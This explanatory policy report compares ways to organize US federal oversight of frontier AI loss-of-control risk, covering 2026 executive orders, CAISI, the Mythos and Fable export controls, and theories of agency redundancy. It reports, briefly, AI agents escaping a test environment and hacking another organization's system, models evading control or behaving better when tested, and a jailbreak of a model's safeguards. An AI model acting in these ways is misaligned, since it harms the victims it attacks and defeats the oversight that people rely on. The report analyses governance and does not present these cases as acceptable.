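# A single regulator, a lead agency or White House coordination for frontier AI risk in the United States

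## Frontier AI, loss of control and three ways to organize oversight

No U.S. federal agency is clearly responsible for the risk that an advanced AI system escapes human control. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed three broad ways to assign this responsibility: a single regulator with legal power over the companies that build such systems, a lead agency that directs work it shares with other departments, or coordination by the president's staff. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law, several competing bills were in circulation, and a White House task force was negotiating voluntary safeguards with the largest developers.

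### The risk and where it comes from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a definition nearly identical to the one in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the think tank American Action Forum. Building such a model costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms that do it at five to ten.

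Turning that into law is harder, because a company has to be able to tell whether a statute covers it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set its threshold at 10^26 operations of computing used in training. That same month OpenAI released o1, which performs better when it uses more computing to answer a question, so much of its ability comes from computing used after training. The far smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. They would rather regulate companies based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Anthropic combined both ideas in a framework it proposed in June 2026. As the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover only developers that train very large models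 and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

Loss of control has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that a search of the AI literature and other safety-critical industries found none. Proposed definitions differ mainly in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses the term for risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) reserves it for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a similar threshold,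 "no clear path to regaining control", but includes a wide range of causes. The loss can involve one system or many and can be accidental or intentional, including through a human decision to release a highly autonomous system.

For assigning responsibility, loss of control is better defined as an AI system acting outside what its developers authorized when people cannot readily correct or stop it. This definition covers the catastrophic scenarios and also events like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, when a group of its AI agents left a test environment and hacked into another organization's system. A stricter definition, which requires the loss of control to be irreversible, suits forecasters, but an agency whose mandate began only when nobody could regain control could do little.

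The likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control is disputed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require both the capability to undermine human control (evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans) and a propensity to use that capability. In February, the report concluded that systems showed early signs of the capabilities, at levels too low to cause a severe loss of control. The incidents that followed in the summer bear on both conditions, though Baker Botts noted in November that no disclosed incident had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

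Loss of control is hard for Washington to regulate because the risk originates inside a few companies, while the harm can reach any network, industry or country. Most federal regulators cover one industry and whatever goes wrong in it. *A 'Department of AI'?*, published in the Washington Examiner, reported that skeptics of a single AI agency defended this arrangement in 2023. They said a healthcare provider that uses AI is entirely different from a transportation company that uses it, and common rules would serve both poorly. That is a good argument about the uses of AI, but it doesn't apply to loss of control, which has to be governed inside the developer, possibly before any hospital or railway has bought a product. A health regulator can make a hospital secure its network, but it has no authority over the laboratory whose agent attacked that network. When every agency is limited in this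 way, the result is a jurisdictional gap, a risk that falls outside every mandate.

Careless drafting can also create such a gap. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. As Broadband Breakfast points out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The July breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model, so on its face the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

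### Three structures

A single regulator is one body with statutory power to set and enforce rules for frontier AI developers. The clearest current example is the National AI Charter Authority in a framework that Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released on October 1, 2026. She modeled it on the supervision of national banks. AI companies would need a charter to operate, renewed every ten years, and federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal has not yet introduced the framework as a bill.

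A lead agency directs shared work while other agencies keep their own legal powers. Under Lieu's bill, which comes close to this model, the Department of Homeland Security would write the rules and could order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. The department would have to ask for their views, but it would need their agreement only if the bill required concurrence.

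Under White House coordination, presidential staff manage several agencies but have little or no regulatory power of their own. The current example is the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026 (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It still draws on an existing office through Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies.

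Almost every proposal combines elements of the three approaches. Jayapal's authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, but Congress would vote on the larger ones, which presumably include every frontier developer. A draft called the Great American AI Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) expects CAISI to collaborate with Justice, Energy, Defense, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. A bill from Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would first have the Energy Department evaluate advanced systems and, within 360 days, send Congress a recommendation for permanent oversight that could include a new agency, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal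 AI Risk Evaluation Act* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

Companies have split along similar lines since at least 2023. That year, OpenAI and Microsoft asked for a new national agency that would license developers. Google preferred a central body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that would inform the existing sector regulators. The Washington Examiner noted at the time that Google's idea had a weakness, because NIST had no enforcement authority and only Congress could grant it.

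### Where a federal body's power comes from

A federal agency can impose on companies only what a statute allows. The president can tell agencies how to use their powers, usually by executive order, but he cannot create a new legal duty for private companies by order unless a statute or, rarely, his own constitutional power authorizes it. The Supreme Court set that limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952, when it held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

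Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), binds federal officials but not AI companies. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models and to design a framework for early government access. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, and section 5 leaves each agency's legal authority unchanged.

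A president can still use existing statutes, including those that Congress wrote for other problems. When the administration worried about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force the company to withdraw them, as Gold reported for CNN in *'It feels like early COVID'* (2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). So the executive branch can stop a frontier model under present law, but in this case it used powers meant for controlling exports, and Anthropic complained that the action had no basis in technical facts.

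Congress can authorize an agency to spend a sum and then appropriate much less, and only the appropriation pays salaries. CAISI has under $15 million a year and a staff of roughly 30. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about three times the staff. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Jayapal's charter authority would be funded by fees from the companies, which would protect it from a hostile appropriations committee but make it depend on the industry it supervises.

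Presidential backing is the least formal of these sources, but the others can become ineffective without it. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models. A few days later it deleted the announcement at the White House's request. The White House also told the office to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings, according to Gold's sources. All of this happened without the repeal of a law or a budget cut. Presidential backing can also win commitments from companies. On December 3 the six companies that had signed a White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No statute requires them to keep these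 promises, and the White House's attention can move elsewhere.

The statutory route also depends on the president, because he can veto a bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster are probably within reach for an AI bill, but that the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto would be "pretty hard" to find at today's level of concern. After the November midterms, Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Even if they all voted to override a veto, they would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

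### Six functions

Whichever structure the country picks, somebody has to do six jobs. One current proposal or program illustrates each.

1. Set rules. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want to require safety frameworks of frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
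2. See inside developers. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident to Homeland Security.
3. Test models. Under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director decides, from classified measurements, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered".
4. Decide. Anthropic's draft bill would let Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
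5. Respond to emergencies. Gov. Gavin Newsom's recommendations for California, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would let the state order an immediate shutdown.
6. Learn from incidents. A new House caucus on AI safety plans to assess what caused a given failure and advise Congress, though a caucus has no power to compel a company to hand over its records.

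One of these jobs can be done without the others. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post, calls one draft a "visibility" bill and not a "control" bill. The draft would introduce published safety plans, incident reports and twice-yearly audits, but it would not stop a developer from deploying a model after a bad audit. Testing does not replace learning either. Ho and two co-authors, quoted in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, argue that testing before release cannot identify every risk. The July breach happened during a test.

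Safeguards on the decision to suspend a model can slow the response to an emergency. Anthropic's draft requires Commerce to go through a court to suspend a model and bars every other federal agency from suspending one. This protects developers from arbitrary orders, which Anthropic has itself experienced, but in an emergency the government would have to wait for the court. Lieu would have Homeland Security issue the order itself, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying it.

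### What the evidence can support

No federal body has yet held this role with binding power, so any comparison of the three structures relies on theory, the record of 2023 to 2026, and analogies with other fields. California comes closest among the states, with SB 53, which counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must report.

Theory can show which powers a task requires and who has an incentive to hide what, but not whether a real agency would hire well or stand firm under pressure. The recent record is concrete but hard to interpret, because so much of the oversight was voluntary and poorly funded. CAISI's retreat in May is weak evidence of how a lead agency in Commerce would perform with a statute, $100 million and a president who wanted it to succeed.

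Analogies supply most of the remaining evidence. Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, told Gold that frontier models "should be treated as dangerous materials", like virus samples and radioactive sources. The comparison holds for the duty of care but not for stability. A quantity of plutonium has much the same properties from one year to the next, whereas a model's abilities change with the software around it and the computing power it runs on. A model's safety certificate can therefore go out of date even if the model itself hasn't changed. Finance looks closer in that respect, since Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already supervises whole firms in banking and insurance, where risky products change fast. But bank examiners can measure capital, while researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous propensities and which measurements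 should cause concern.

Cybersecurity, biosecurity and intelligence are useful comparisons because they involve the same departments, but each differs from AI in an important way. In cyber defense, agencies and victims mostly face an outside attacker, whereas after a loss of control the developer is the source of the problem, the best-informed witness and the party with the most to lose from disclosing what happened. The federal government has long overseen dangerous biological research largely through its grants, but frontier developers rely on private money. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates government agencies, so that office's record is useful evidence on whether a coordinator can get agencies to share information but provides almost no evidence on whether one can get a company to stop what it is doing.

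## How federal responsibility for frontier AI came to be divided

By September 2026, two presidents had assembled the federal arrangement for frontier AI from executive orders, voluntary agreements and a few emergency decisions, without an overall design. Congress had written none of it into law.

### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, dividing responsibility for AI among several departments. The Commerce Department would collect information from developers and, through NIST, write guidance on testing. The Energy Department would build tools to evaluate models for nuclear and biological dangers, Homeland Security would deal with critical infrastructure, and a White House council would coordinate them. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission,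 over which presidents have traditionally had less control.

Biden's order placed one significant obligation on developers. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to Commerce on the training, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its red-team tests. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The order did not give Commerce the power to stop a release.

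Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also counted loss of control among the dangers. It defined the most worrying models by what they might do, such as help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those abilities.

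Commerce set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST to handle testing. The institute began work in 2024 and reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Commerce kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

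Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists the center's duties as managing the voluntary agreements, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating other agencies on AI risks. No statute sets out any of these duties. CAISI has published results, including evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Before the spring of 2026, the government had an office that could test a frontier model and publish the results, but no office responsible for deciding how to respond to a bad result.

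### Mythos and the fight over who tests models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be released publicly. It gave the model to 12 US technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own software, then to about 40 more companies in consultation with US security agencies. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Anthropic later submitted a list of 111 trusted organizations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. Officials were already approving who could use a private company's model, though no statute or executive order had given them that task. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response, largely because attackers using Mythos could threaten the financial system.

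CAISI was poorly placed to take charge. That same month the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall led the center afterward.

Sean Cairncross, who directs the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that Congress created in 2021, proposed instead a large evaluation center in the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thinks this made good sense because the intelligence agencies know cybersecurity deeply and understand what an adversary could do with a capable model. Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA was already testing Mythos. National security officials argued that intelligence agencies, not a civilian standards body, should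 evaluate a model with these offensive abilities before its public release.

Commerce officials resisted, arguing that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if spies ran the tests and that other countries would see safety testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. CAISI also had signed agreements and a head start. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person involved who called the contest between Commerce and the security aides a "knife fight". A group of pro-industry aides opposed both camps because they thought any regulation could slow American companies down.

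Both sides had a point, depending on which danger they had in mind. For a model that finds software flaws, the NSA is the obvious judge. But Uren points out that companies also worry about models helping with chemical and biological weapons, where the NSA has no special expertise. He concludes that intelligence agencies should take part in testing but not be in charge of it. The risk of losing control of a model strengthens his case. The NSA can judge whether a model could break out of a network, but the researchers who study whether it would try work mostly in companies, universities and offices like CAISI.

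CAISI's announcement on May 5 came during this fight. Its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI allowed evaluations before and after release, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). When the White House had the announcement page taken down, it told CAISI that the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign, according to Gold's sources. The Next Web reported that the staff who removed the page never learned the reason. Both accounts may be true if the center's managers didn't pass the explanation on to staff.

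Keeping CAISI out of interagency meetings did more damage than deleting a web page, because the people with the most experience testing these models were absent when other departments discussed what the test results meant.

Trump then cancelled the signing of that order at the last minute, on May 21, because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. The order would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required reports from developers of the most powerful systems, according to The Next Web, which relied on a draft that Axios obtained. The industry's allies inside the administration had lobbied against the order, calling it a copy of Biden's approach.

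### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Most of it concerns cyber defense. Section 2 gives agencies 30 days to better protect military and civilian government systems. CISA must issue binding directives to federal agencies and help hospitals, community banks and utilities get AI-enabled defenses. Section 2(d) directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

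Section 3 covers the models themselves. The Treasury, the Pentagon's NSA and Homeland Security's CISA design the system, and they must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through the director of NIST). The text the White House published does not mention CAISI, which is part of NIST.

Under section 3(a), the three agencies build the classified process and set the threshold above which a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, and must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Commerce is not on that list, so the department with the government's main testing office helps design the process but has no guaranteed say in which models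 are covered.

Section 3(b) lets a developer ask whether a model under development counts as covered and help choose the trusted partners who receive the model after the government's 30 days of early access. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Section 3(c) keeps all of this voluntary.

Wilson Sonsini finds several problems for developers in this design. The order leaves the definition of advanced cyber capabilities to the classified process. The government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", has no deadline for answering a company's questions, and gives developers little they could use to dispute a designation. The firm also notes that the ban on licensing in section 3(c) does not mention export controls, and it considers a covered model a strong candidate for them.

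Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize crimes that people use AI to commit, especially breaking into computers. A developer whose agent breaks into a network against the developer's wishes would be harder to prosecute, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access. Section 5 provides that the order creates no right to sue.

The benchmark in section 3(a) is the order's main weakness on loss of control. The NSA would still catch some of the relevant models, because a system that escapes its developer's network probably needs hacking ability to break through some defenses. But the benchmark doesn't cover deception, resistance to shutdown or a tendency to exceed instructions, so a model with moderate hacking skills and a strong tendency to evade oversight could fall below the threshold. Biden's definition included evasion of human control as a danger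 in its own right, but Trump's order has no equivalent.

Timing is also a problem because the government gets access for the 30 days before a planned release to partners, and a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before that. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July were running an unreleased model.

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's finding that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role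 and asked that CAISI work alongside the agency and keep publishing where possible.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on June 9. The company's relations with security officials were already bad. It had expanded the list of Mythos users beyond the 111 organizations the government had approved, and the additions included a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

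Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and Commerce gave it 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5.

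The rule also applied inside the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals. By 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides describe that day differently. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A source close to the company denied to Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that it had refused. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. An administration official complained in the Axios article that Anthropic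 went ahead knowing that someone might find a jailbreak. Both claims could be true, since Anthropic had said publicly that it expected jailbreaks, and one part of the government may have accepted a risk that another part did not.

The narrower technical dispute was over whether the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. Officials maintained that it did, but they published no evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, that it had uncovered only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. A public assessment from CAISI might have shown who was right, but the White House had just told CAISI to stop publishing.

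According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on what happened. Politico named seven officials in the deliberations, including Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, and none of them worked at CAISI. Fall met with Anthropic the following Monday, three days after the models went offline.

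Lutnick formally made the decision, using Commerce's legal authority. Transformer describes the real process as a contest for influence among Sacks, Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick himself. Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had a large part in both starting and ending the episode.

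The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick invoked a provision on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that Commerce had never used, according to an expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Other experts objected that export rules do not cover remote access, which is how customers use these models, since the models themselves stay on American servers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

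Commerce backed down in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce made this private bargain with one company before the agencies had finished the voluntary system that Trump had ordered on June 2.

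### The request to OpenAI

In late June ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who had no formal part in the request, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

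OpenAI agreed and started with 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. He said publicly that he did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked having the government pick his customers.

CAISI's tests played a larger role this time. It ran additional evaluations while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and on July 7 a source told Axios that the company had a green light. The model launched publicly two days later. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. A week earlier, though, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according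 to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (2026).

The official was right about the law. OpenAI could have refused, and section 3(c) forbids using the order to create a licensing system. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce forced OpenAI's closest rival to withdraw its best products, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree. In practice, there was an approval process, with no published standard, no deadline and no single official in charge.

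### CAISI and its British counterpart

Neither CAISI nor the UK's AI Security Institute can order a developer to do anything. They differ greatly in their resources and in the attention their governments give them.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Commerce Department, inside NIST | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much |
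| Staff | About 30 | More than three times as many |
| Legal basis | No statute defines its duties | No statute of its own |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in the developers' reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | None | Several |

CAISI's $15 million is less secure than it looks because, according to Transformer, only $10 million came from appropriations. The other $5 million came from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. The last row of the table may understate CAISI's contribution, since CAISI can pass findings to a developer privately. Still, the British institute had tested Fable's safeguards before release, and its findings reached the public through the companies' own reports.

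The UK institute has managed without a statute, which weakens the common explanation that CAISI's trouble comes from lacking one. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, so its results reach people who can act on them. CAISI's staff include Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent among the best in Washington. But in 2026 the president's office did not want to hear from it. A statute could not change that, but it would make the center harder to silence. Members of Congress have proposed several bills to write the center into law, enlarge it or move it.

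### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days Trump had allowed for a voluntary framework ended on August 1. In early August the White House showed company representatives the finished version at a meeting but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reported that companies were working largely from memory. They still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models counted as covered.

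The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the one OpenAI had disclosed in July. Federal officials had done less to assign responsibility for learning from incidents than for any of the other five functions of oversight. The clearinghouse under section 2(d) collects software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the systems an AI might attack, and has no duty to study why an AI attacked those systems.

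Administration officials told Gold that responsibility is deliberately spread across ONCD, Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon because AI touches so many industries. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort" when the Journal asked about CAISI. Defenders add that a fixed regulatory system could soon be obsolete. Jordan Rae Kelly, who handled cyber incidents at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, similarly argued in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* that agencies can no longer take days or weeks to decide whether to disclose a software flaw, because AI finds flaws in seconds and attackers exploit them in minutes. She thought the administration had not been clear, but that clarity was hard to achieve.

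Flexibility is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of law, as the trouble with the 10^26 threshold showed, but a weaker reason to leave the decision-maker unnamed. An agency can revise a benchmark every month and still be the one a developer calls when a model escapes. In August 2026, a developer whose model had escaped could have called the NSA about its model's hacking ability, CAISI about its tests, CISA about the victim's network, or Lutnick, Bessent or Cairncross about whether it could keep operating. None of them had an assigned duty to take charge. Trump's next steps, a voluntary accord with six companies on September 29 and the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, moved more of the work into the White House.

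## What divided responsibility gains and loses

Scholars of public administration have argued since the 1960s about whether overlap among government offices, like that in federal AI oversight in 2026, is waste or a safeguard. The answer depends mostly on whether the agencies check for the same danger and on how many of them must agree before anyone acts.

### Overlap as insurance

The modern defense of overlap starts with the political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 paper *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Reformers of his day saw two offices with the same job as an easy way to save money. Landau borrowed a result from engineering, that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if a spare takes over when one fails. He thought the Constitution worked this way too, since the two chambers of Congress, the veto, the courts and the states can each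 catch mistakes the others miss.

Suppose three hypothetical agencies review a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Each additional reviewer with the same miss rate and independent errors would cut that chance by a factor of five, so a fourth would lower it to 0.16%.

In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor formally modeled the argument that overlapping agencies can improve reliability and tested it on urban transit agencies. He showed that a second agency adds some reliability as long as it sometimes succeeds when the first one fails, even if their errors aren't fully independent. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in a 2006 article that Congress can deliberately give two agencies the same jurisdiction, because competition gives each a reason to build expertise.

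Competition between agencies improves testing only if the losing agency keeps its job and can go on checking the winner. The rivalry between CAISI and the intelligence agencies in the spring of 2026 did not meet that condition, because the White House sidelined CAISI.

The arithmetic also assumes that all the reviewers are looking for the same danger. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish redundancy from "shared regulatory space", where Congress has given agencies overlapping and fragmented mandates. If one agency tests only for hacking, another only for help with biological weapons and a third only for resistance to shutdown, none of them backs up the others. If a model has all three problems and each agency independently misses its own 20% of the time, at least one problem gets through in 48.8% of cases. Much of the 2026 arrangement looks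 more like this than like the redundancy Landau described.

### Shared errors and slack

Independent errors are rare in practice. Reliability engineers call a single event that disables several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. In 2011 one tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so having many of them helped very little.

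A standard way to estimate the effect of common causes is to split each reviewer's misses into a shared part and a separate part. If each reviewer has a 20% miss rate and 30% of those misses share a common cause, the shared part is 6% and the separate part is 14%. The chance that all three reviewers miss the danger is then about 0.06 + 0.14³, or 6.3%, nearly eight times the 0.8% chance if their misses were independent. Hiring more reviewers would barely help because the chance can't fall below 6%. Finding out what causes the shared misses would help more.

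Several problems could make different agencies' tests of frontier models fail together. Reviewers who rely on a developer's own tests will miss whatever those tests miss. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it could fool every tester in the same way. An error in the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 would affect every agency that relies on it. Political pressure can also affect several agencies at once, because the White House that silenced CAISI could have given the same instruction to any executive agency. The British institute's tests are valuable partly because an American president can't stop them by calling a cabinet secretary, although the institute still depends on companies for access.

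Reviewers may also work less hard when others share the task. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work had treated agencies' behavior as fixed. In his model, a politician chooses how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies have their own policy preferences and decide how much effort to make. Several agencies can do worse than one in this model, because each leaves the work to the others.

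An agency has less reason to be careful when others review the same dangers. If two other agencies each independently miss 20% of dangers, a third agency's diligence matters only for the 4% that both miss, yet it has to do the full work in every case. If all three become less careful until each misses 58.5% of dangers, together they miss 0.585³, or 20%, which is no better than one careful reviewer and costs three times as much.

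Ting also found that overlap helps a politician who distrusts the agencies' preferences, though it helps less if at least one agency already wants roughly what the politician wants. For example, if Congress worried that Commerce would go easy on developers because the department also promotes American technology abroad, it would have a reason to add a reviewer with different loyalties. Requiring each reviewer to record its finding before seeing the others' would reduce slacking, because everyone could later tell who had missed what.

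### Who must agree and who may stop

After a danger is detected, somebody has to act on the finding. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organization's structure combines the mistakes of the people in it. It compares two extreme structures, a hierarchy, in which a project needs approval from one unit and then another, and a polyarchy, in which either unit can approve it alone.

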